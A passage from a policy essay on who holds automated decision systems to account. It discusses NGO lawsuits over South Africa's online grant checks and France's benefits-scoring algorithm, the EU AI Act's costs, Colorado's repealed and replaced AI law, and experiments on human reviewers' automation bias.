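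Political pressure is harder to remedy. The EU directive prohibits governments from instructing an equality body and requires open procedures for appointing and dismissing its leaders. But the directive also allows the body to remain inside a ministry, with safeguards, and its budget is still proposed by the government it may have to investigate.

The United States shows how quickly a regulator can change course. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley in 2024, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners, leaving it without the quorum it needed for major decisions. That April, he issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and by the end of September the commission was closing its unresolved disparate impact complaints. Mobley's case survived because he had brought it himself, and other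 people could still sue on their own because the law had not changed.

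## The case for non-governmental organisations and affected people

Few people who depend on benefits can afford to sue, and if a regulator changes its approach, there may be no public body to sue for them. Campaign groups, trade unions and advice centres can act for them, and often hear of harm first. Ilse Marin would probably have taken her refusal letter to a tenants' association within days, while the appeal body read her file five months later. If a dozen members had brought in the same two-line letter, the association's staff would have had reason to suspect a faulty rule and not just a careless caseworker. They would also have known why poor tenants move so often.

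These groups can speak for people whom politicians can safely ignore. Foreign nationals usually cannot vote in national elections, so a minister risks little when a website for residence permits fails. After several organisations went to court over such a website, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the state in May 2026 to guarantee foreigners normal access to it (Conseil d'État, *Public services*, 2026).

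They can also sue a government that will not investigate itself. In 2025 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net revealed that family benefits offices had checked claimants at the request of the police. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it was suing over the agreements that allow the police and the benefits offices to exchange information (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

### What campaigners ask of states and companies

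Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now published their demands in May 2018 as the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) records that Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, endorsed it.

Most of the demands concern governments. Governments should investigate a system for discrimination before they buy it and for as long as they use it, and tell the public where they use machine learning. In high-risk settings, they should not use systems that nobody can properly scrutinise. They should also make clear which bodies or individuals are legally responsible for the decisions.

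Companies should look for discriminatory outcomes, prevent them and publish what they find. If a system carries a significant risk of human rights abuses, its developer should submit it to an independent audit. Nobody should use the system if the risk remains too high. People whom a system has discriminated against should be told that it happened and how to challenge the result.

Much of this resembles the UN Guiding Principles and the later AI Act, but the Declaration goes further than either by suggesting that governments include affected groups "as actors with decision-making power" when they design, test and review a system. Under this proposal, a tenant in Marin's city who had moved four times might have sat on the panel that approved the score.

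The Declaration is not itself binding, although it restates treaty obligations that bind states. It gives campaign groups no duties and leaves the "primary duty" with the state.

### South Africa's online grant

In May 2020 the South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays R370, or about $23. More than 16 million people benefited in the early stages, according to the High Court of South Africa in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

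New regulations in April 2022 lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month and allowed people to apply only online. The social security agency used two automated checks, neither of which needed machine learning. The first checked whether applicants appeared in government databases that might indicate another source of money, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. For the second, the agency asked the banks how much had entered each applicant's account that month. If the total exceeded the limit, the agency refused the grant, even if the money was a one-off gift or belonged to a relative who shared the account. Applicants could appeal, but only online and without new evidence.

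Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, compares the lower figure with the original 16 million in allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026). That comparison exaggerates the effect of the new rules, because the 16 million benefited over a longer period. The monthly figures also suggest that the checks were not the main cause of the fall, because applications dropped from 15.8 million to 8.1 million while the agency approved about 69 percent of them in both months. The figures do not show how many people stayed away because of the website and how many because of the lower income limit.

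Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued over the lower limit in June 2022. The government settled and raised the limit to R624 that August. By March 2023 the agency was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, began a broader lawsuit in July 2023. They challenged the online-only rule, both checks, the appeal procedure and the size of the grant. Recipients gave supporting sworn statements about how the system had excluded them.

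The government replied that online applications were quick and reduced fraud, and that the bank check was the most reliable way to prove people's income. It said people without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their chief. The National Treasury, which made most of the government's case, added that the country could not afford a larger grant.

### The High Court's reasoning

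On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the two organisations on almost every point. He agreed that the state needs safeguards when it pays out public money, but said that they must be reasonable and fair, and that the state may not use them to save money by excluding eligible people. He concluded that the government had done this. It knew that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

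Twala found no good reason to make some of the poorest people in the country apply online when applicants for other grants could go to an office. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he called it "absurd" to expect applicants to update the government's records. By that reasoning, Marin's agency could not blame her for the previous tenant's record. Twala also rejected the bank check, which the agency had called a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. He held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so an occasional gift does not count.

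The judge ordered the government to accept applications at the agency's offices and to allow new evidence on appeal. He declared the R370 grant and the R624 limit invalid because inflation had eroded them, but left ministers to choose new amounts. They had four months to produce a plan for raising both.

Twala quoted an earlier Constitutional Court judgment that lawsuits over social rights can "exact a detailed accounting from government". This is close to what Bovens means by accountability, with the court as the forum. But Twala wrote that the social development department and its agency had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" by leaving the Treasury to answer for rules that were theirs.

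### The appeal

Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because he thought the case complex and serious enough to deserve a higher court's attention (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The organisations' figures come from *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), and the cost figures come from *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026).

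| Claim | Made by | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The database checks have a 33 percent error rate, wrongly excluding people | The organisations | They gave the High Court a similar estimate, 35 percent, which researchers had based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs |
| The system rejects 99 percent of appeals | The organisations | Appeals repeated the same checks without new evidence, so a failed appeal does not prove that the refusal was correct |
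| The changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year | The Treasury | The total depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is not the price of accepting applications at offices |
| The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion a year | The organisations | This was less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget, but similar steps would leave the grant far below the food poverty line for years |

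The food poverty line, the official estimate of what a person needs for food alone, is now R855 a month (allAfrica, 2026). How much of the gap South Africa can afford to close is a political question as well as a legal one. But if the software refuses someone whose income is below the government's own limit, correcting that mistake means spending money the person was already entitled to under the rules.

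The agency's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. He warned that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", with about 15 million people on the system. His warning is a weak argument against letting people apply at an office, because staff there could enter the application into the same system. It is a better argument against striking down both automated checks, because the regulations would then leave the agency with little more than the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire.

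The judges seemed sceptical about the website. One asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at an office. The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, as a "friend of the court", an outsider who offers expertise. The Center argues that automating grants without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory, as Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) explains. Gaffley is the Center's legal director, so his account of the case is not neutral.

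The appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people still receive R370 a month. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but the Treasury has insisted that a permanent income support policy wait for the ruling. The lawsuit has therefore helped delay the reform that might replace the grant, though the Treasury also doubts that the country can afford such a reform.

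### Two European lawsuits

The Dutch government lost a comparable case in February 2020. Civil liberties groups and the trade union federation FNV had challenged SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The Hague District Court held that the legislation violated the right to private life because it provided too little transparency and too few safeguards. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods. The groups did not have to prove that the system had wrongly flagged any particular person. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

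In the French case, the national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses software that scores households to choose which ones to check. Each month the software analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Being unemployed, having a low income or receiving disability benefits raises the score. People with unstable incomes may well make more mistakes, because they have more changes to report. The legal question is whether this justifies checking poor and disabled people more often.

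Fifteen organisations asked the agency to withdraw the score. It did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal, so they challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État (application published by Amnesty International, 2024). Ten more groups joined in January 2026. According to the trade union Solidaires, the agency had earlier refused to release its source code, and the coalition obtained an internal study from 2025 recognising the software's discriminatory effects.

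The agency then published a new model, which it has used since January 2026. This was a step towards openness, but the lawsuit concerned the old model. In a court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said it had formally requested the 2018 version and was still waiting for an answer. According to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the plaintiffs expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the judges to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. The case was still pending in February 2026, and it is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled since.

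### What organisations need in order to sue

An organisation first needs standing, the right to bring a case. South Africa's constitution lets anyone go to court in the public interest when a constitutional right is at stake. US federal courts normally require an organisation to show that it or one of its members has suffered a concrete injury, which is difficult if people do not know that software scored them.

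The European Court of Human Rights also usually requires the applicant to be a victim, but it made an exception in *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014). Câmpeanu, a young Roma man with HIV and a severe learning disability, died in a psychiatric hospital. He had no relatives or guardian to act for him, so the Court let an organisation bring the case even though he had never authorised it.

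Collective actions let one claimant represent many people. Dutch law allows foundations and associations to sue over shared interests if they meet certain conditions, such as rules on governance. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the AI Act. But the directive applies only to businesses that harm consumers, so it might help people who were refused loans by a bank's scoring software, but not Marin, who was claiming a public benefit.

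Article 80 of the GDPR could help her. It has two parts:

- Marin can authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain to the authority or sue for her. It can also claim compensation if national law allows.
- A member state may let such organisations complain and sue without anyone's authorisation, though not for compensation.

Governments can choose not to let organisations sue without authorisation from an affected person, just as they can choose not to let equality bodies sue in their own name. In a 2022 case against Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that a German consumer association could sue without such authorisation and without identifying a particular victim.

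Organisations also need evidence. The French groups used the law on access to public documents, and the DWP's first analysis of bias became public only after a freedom of information request. These laws have exceptions for matters such as fraud prevention, which is the purpose of many scoring systems. If a system is open to the public, organisations can instead test it from outside, as Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements.

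Lawsuits also cost money, and in many countries the loser pays the winner's lawyers, which can deter small organisations from suing. In South Africa, people who lose a constitutional case against the state usually do not have to pay its legal costs unless the case was frivolous. When the government loses, it normally pays the other side's costs, and Twala ordered it to pay those of the two organisations.

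### Whom the organisations answer to

The Institute for Economic Justice is unelected, yet it asked judges to change how a government spends tax revenue. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that more money for this grant would leave less for other priorities, and the people who depend on those were not in court. This is a serious objection to letting a lawsuit determine the size of the grant, and Twala partly accepted it by leaving the amounts to ministers. It has less force against his findings on the databases, because voters did not choose to have officials refuse people on the basis of outdated records. In any case, an organisation only brings the claim, and a judge decides it after hearing the government.

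Organisations also choose their cases, and they have reason to prefer large systems and sympathetic victims. Twenty-five organisations challenged a score that covers half of France, while a city's rent support software might attract none. Someone with an old fraud conviction may struggle to find an organisation to support them when a system wrongly flags them. Broad coalitions reduce this problem. European Network Against Racism's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* lists plaintiffs that include groups for disabled people, migrants, Roma, single mothers and the unemployed. But a group's leaders may want a landmark judgment when its members would prefer a quick settlement.

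Donors influence which problems receive attention. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, the foundation head Vilas Dhar admits that funders have favoured training courses and conferences over work on redress and independent oversight. The index received money from the British and Canadian governments, both of which it scores, but it still includes the United Kingdom among the countries with credible reports of unacceptable-risk AI use. A group that relies on a single donor might find such independence harder.

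Lawsuits usually come after the harm. More than four and a half years after South Africa's rules of April 2022, the appeal court has still not decided the case. An appeal there normally suspends the original order, so the organisations' win has not yet changed the system for most applicants. Black Sash, by contrast, got the income limit raised in about two months. Its demand was narrower and the government was willing to settle, which suggests that a limited demand can sometimes help people in urgent need more than a broad one.

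Organisations also cannot enforce anything themselves. Twala's order lets the two South African groups return to court if the government's plans prove inadequate. They would supervise compliance, but only a judge could compel it. Amnesty has published influential research on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it could not order anyone to repay the families.

Defenders of these organisations accept most of this, but reply that the groups supplement public duties rather than replace them. The Toronto Declaration leaves the primary duty with the state. An unelected group with limited money can reasonably warn of a problem or bring a case, as long as an authority with more power has to respond. Such a group would be a poor substitute for the agency's own testing. South African recipients had to swear statements to show that the government's databases were wrong, although the agency already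 knew the data was unreliable and could have checked their records before refusing them.

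## The case for relying on existing law and voluntary company practice

Judge Twala ruled against South Africa's grant system by applying the constitution and ordinary rules of fair administration, without an AI statute. Ed Bridges won his case against the police under British equality, privacy and data protection law, and Derek Mobley is suing Workday under civil rights statutes that predate its software by decades. Some lawyers, economists and industry groups conclude that existing law binds whoever makes a decision, whether or not they use software. They would enforce that law, let companies manage the remaining risks, and add special duties for AI only where someone can identify a specific gap.

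### Laws that do not mention AI

The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a general version of this argument in 1996, when lawyers were starting to talk about a law of cyberspace. He said that courts hear many cases about horse sales, veterinary care and people kicked by horses, but that a course on "the law of the horse" would miss the general principles that decide those cases.

Technology-neutral law also does not need to define AI. A ban on indirect discrimination or a duty to give reasons applies to a trained model and to a simple written rule, which the AI Act may not cover.

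Consumer law can apply to private companies' use of AI. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case it had brought against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid under a ban on unfair business practices that dates from 1938. Rite Aid's facial recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

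People who hold this view also compare software with the officials and recruiters it replaces, who have prejudices too. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City arrest records and simulated its use in bail decisions. They estimated that it could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. If a tool like that works, delaying it harms people. But somebody has to test each tool to find out whether it works, and the admissions program at St George's was no fairer than the staff it imitated.

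### What special rules cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated the cost of complying with its proposed AI Act. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Task | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data, writing documentation and informing deployers | The provider, for each system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Having an outside body review the documentation | The provider, but only for the few systems that need an outside assessment | €3,000–7,500 |
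| Human oversight | The deployer, every year | €5,000–8,000 |

The first item is about 4 percent of the development cost. The full list of tasks came to around €10,000, but the Commission assumed companies would do a third of the work anyway. Providers of hiring and benefits software avoid the second item because they assess their own products.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that these figures left out the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk product must run. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, which is more than the average AI system costs to build. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff replied that most companies already had one. That is plausible for a manufacturer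 of medical devices, but less so for a start-up whose only product ranks job applicants.

The Commission expected compliance to cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, while Mueller's think tank predicted more than €10 billion a year. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the think tank had ignored the Act's restriction to high-risk systems, which the Commission assumed would make up 5 to 15 percent of the market.

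Small companies have more reason to complain. By the Commission's figures, €6,000 to €7,000 is about 4 percent of the value that an average small or medium-sized company adds in a year, about 10 percent for a company with fewer than ten employees, and about 0.01 percent for a large one. The Commission wrote that the Act would not create a barrier to entry for small companies, but it conceded that the costs might discourage some of them "at the margin".

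Costs have probably risen since, because the technical standards are late. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that a lack of standards would make compliance 34 percent more expensive, based on a survey of organisations that had pledged to prepare for the Act early. That average counts the 40 percent who gave no figure as expecting no increase, and leaving them out raises it to about 57 percent. But companies that wanted a delay had a reason to guess high. The same caution applies to KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, which describes a small legal technology company facing about a thousand pages of regulatory material.

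Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main faults are in its design. The same standards are supposed to serve hospitals, schools and the police, so a standard that works for one may be of little use to another. Few outside bodies are qualified to assess products that also fall under other EU laws. Raposo says postponing the high-risk duties solved none of this and gave everyone "more time to remain uncertain". That uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. Raposo also doubts that rules this complex protect fundamental rights better than simpler ones would.

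But Raposo does not call for the Act's repeal, and praises the new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent because it addresses a specific, demonstrable problem. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* is more hostile to the Act. It describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each child and would not enter the European market because he believed such software would soon be illegal there. The Act generally permits software that assesses pupils but treats it as high-risk, so he had either misunderstood the law or decided that compliance was not worth the trouble, and in both cases European pupils would not get the software.

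### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state in May 2024 and repealed it two years later without ever applying it. The act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if they followed the act's more specific requirements, such as annual impact assessments.

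Critics objected to the act's broad scope, unclear requirements and burden on local businesses, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They first delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the act in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the original was lawful.

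Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change in Colorado's law to wider worries about overregulation, as reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay. A bipartisan committee of legislators recommended the new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
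|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No special duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, though a prominent link or sign is enough |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and an appeal to a person where technically feasible | A plain description of the software's role within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
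| Enforcement | By the attorney general only | By the attorney general only, usually after 60 days' warning until 2030 |

The new duties start on 1 January 2027. Only a few provisions are in force now, mainly those requiring the attorney general to write detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the rest. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department to implement the act in its first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

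The replacement law is stricter about liability than its reputation suggests. Like Connecticut's law, it bars companies from using the software as an excuse. In a discrimination lawsuit, the court must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. Mobley has spent more than three years in court trying to establish that a software supplier can be liable at all.

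### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that sell software nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

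In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC invited comments on a draft policy statement, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, says the same of the president. They have a strong case, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order and a policy statement does not bind courts. But federal pressure can lead a state to retreat, as it seems to have done in Colorado.

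Only Congress could settle the matter, and it has not passed a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave discrimination law and state rules for deployers alone. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January, so a broad override now looks less likely. Most of Colorado's new act would survive even the June draft, because the act regulates deployers.

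### What companies do voluntarily

Companies that manage AI risks voluntarily usually start from one of two documents. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI, work out whom a system may affect, measure the risks, and act on the results, but nobody checks whether they do. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires similar steps, and an outside auditor can certify a company that follows it. The certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show that a particular hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. Workday announced in 2025 that it had obtained this certificate, but Mobley can learn little from it about why employers rejected him.

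Some companies also have review boards that examine sensitive products before launch, but the boards' power depends on management. Most members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised the company against testing a Taser-armed drone. Axon announced one anyway in 2022, and nine board members resigned.

Proponents expect concern for reputation to provide much of the pressure on companies to act responsibly, and the Commission partly agreed in 2021. It predicted that public hostility would make providers of high-risk systems pay attention to representative data "regardless of legal obligations". Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after its engineers found that it marked down women's CVs, and the interview software company HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces after EPIC complained to the FTC. But the public learned about Amazon's tool only because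 insiders talked to Reuters, and reputational risk did not stop Meta from rejecting the French ruling on its job advertisements.

Recent evidence on voluntary practice is thin and rather mixed. In 2025 the Commission observed that companies train their staff in AI without a legal duty, and used this to justify replacing such a duty with official encouragement, but it did not measure the quality of the training. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping promises about safety, security and social risks. The average score was 53 percent and the highest was 83 percent. The promises mostly concerned advanced general-purpose models, so the scores are weak evidence about employers or benefits agencies. Evidence that NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 leads to fewer wrongful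 refusals is even scarcer, partly because companies seldom publish their refusals.

### When nobody knows to complain

Existing law usually depends on a complainant, and people seldom complain about software they do not know has judged them, as the two complaints under New York City's audit law suggest. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives as one reason for proposing the AI Act that AI systems make it hard for authorities to check compliance with existing rules. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but the FTC settled its case against Rite Aid only after the company had used its cameras for about eight years and stopped in 2020.

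Proponents reply that a narrow disclosure rule would fix this without a new regime. US credit law has worked this way since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons, and if it used a credit report, it must name the agency so that the applicant can dispute mistakes. The rule applies whether a loan officer or a trained model makes the decision. Colorado accepts these notices from lenders in place of the ones its own law requires if they contain the same information.

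Under a rule like Colorado's, Marin would have learned within 30 days that software had influenced the refusal, and she could have asked for the personal data behind it. The right to correct data covers anything used in the decision, including the previous tenant's record, so she might have had her rent support back in weeks instead of five months. However, the act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and an agency could argue that this covers a score for detecting false claims. The act also excludes advertising, so a woman whom Facebook never showed an ad for a mechanic's job would still be told nothing.

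Narrow rules also tend to grow. Colorado's is 24 pages long, with separate provisions for lenders, insurers, schools and hospitals. It gives people a right to human review and requires developers to document their products. Once a narrow rule covers this much, the disagreement with supporters of a special regime is mostly about whether companies must look for discrimination before anyone accuses them of it.

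Individual notices cannot replace that search. A rejected applicant aged 55 may learn that a tool ranked her, but not how it ranked equally qualified people aged 30. Proponents answer that the risk of a lawsuit gives employers enough reason to make the comparison themselves. Colorado also requires employers to keep relevant records for three years. But the risk of a lawsuit motivates employers only if they think one is likely, and the federal government's retreat from disparate impact cases has given them less reason to expect one.

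## Whether a human reviewer keeps the decision a human responsibility

Colorado's new act is one of many laws that rely on a person to check what software recommends. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents that prescribe human oversight, in which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

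Legislators have good reasons for wanting a human reviewer. A caseworker may learn something the software has no data on, for example that a tenant keeps moving to escape a violent partner. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A person can also explain a decision and answer for it. Removing people altogether can be disastrous, as it was when the Australian government took human checks out of the Robodebt scheme.

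Critics reply that a reviewer's signature doesn't show that the reviewer made the decision. They argue that if Ilse Marin's caseworker lacked the time, information or authority to disagree with the score, the software in effect made the decision and the caseworker takes the blame for it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that overseers without training or authority could be worse than none, because they make a system look legitimate. Much of this disagreement is about how many mistakes reviewers catch, which is an empirical question, and the rest is about who should answer for the mistakes they miss.

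### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these rules, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them in, for instance by showing the age of each address record on the screen, or it can specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on every refusal. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

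- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

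If Article 14 already applied to benefits software, Marin's supplier would have had to help caseworkers understand what a score of 82 meant and warn them against trusting it too much. But the supplier could not have given them more than eleven minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues more generally that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The deployer has its own duty to appoint competent overseers and support them. Neither duty specifies what share of mistakes the overseers must catch. An agency could therefore produce all the right manuals and training certificates while its reviewers caught almost nothing, although a regulator might argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 implies some minimum.

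### How a review can fail

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the software did not raise an alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers who observed London police using live facial recognition found the second error. Green recounts that officers judged the software's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

Reviewers can also accept advice that fits their prejudices and question advice that does not, which researchers call selective adherence. A caseworker might accept the red label on a claim from someone with a foreign name but telephone a claimant called Jansen, whose claim has the same label, to ask about the address. The refusals would then be discriminatory even if the scores were fair. Green cites studies of American courts in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with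 the same risk score.

After a mistake, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him with a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". By his own account, however, the software was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. This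 is close to Thompson's view that blame depends on what each person knew and could have done.

Rules on oversight may encourage this kind of blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that when a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. An instruction telling caseworkers to use their own judgement is good advice, but it also gives the provider a defence.

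### What the experiments found

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the first two problems in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, 605 people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, confirmed this, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third study, 1,345 civil servants showed neither problem. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which came shortly before the third study, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

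The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of discriminatory advice, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

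The warning did not prevent discrimination. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic system favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals often rejected the system's advice. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. So reviewers can reject much of a system's advice, including good advice, and still let its discrimination affect their decisions. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, but by about the same amount in all three groups, so it is doubtful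 that the advice increased the effect of their prejudices. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

Participants followed the software much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online, who did not have to be hiring professionals. They had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias. For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

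| What the AI recommended | Estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still changed their choices in some conditions. The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias fell by 13 percent when people first took a test of their unconscious associations, and suggested that companies could use such tests in training. This suggestion is premature because none of the direct comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

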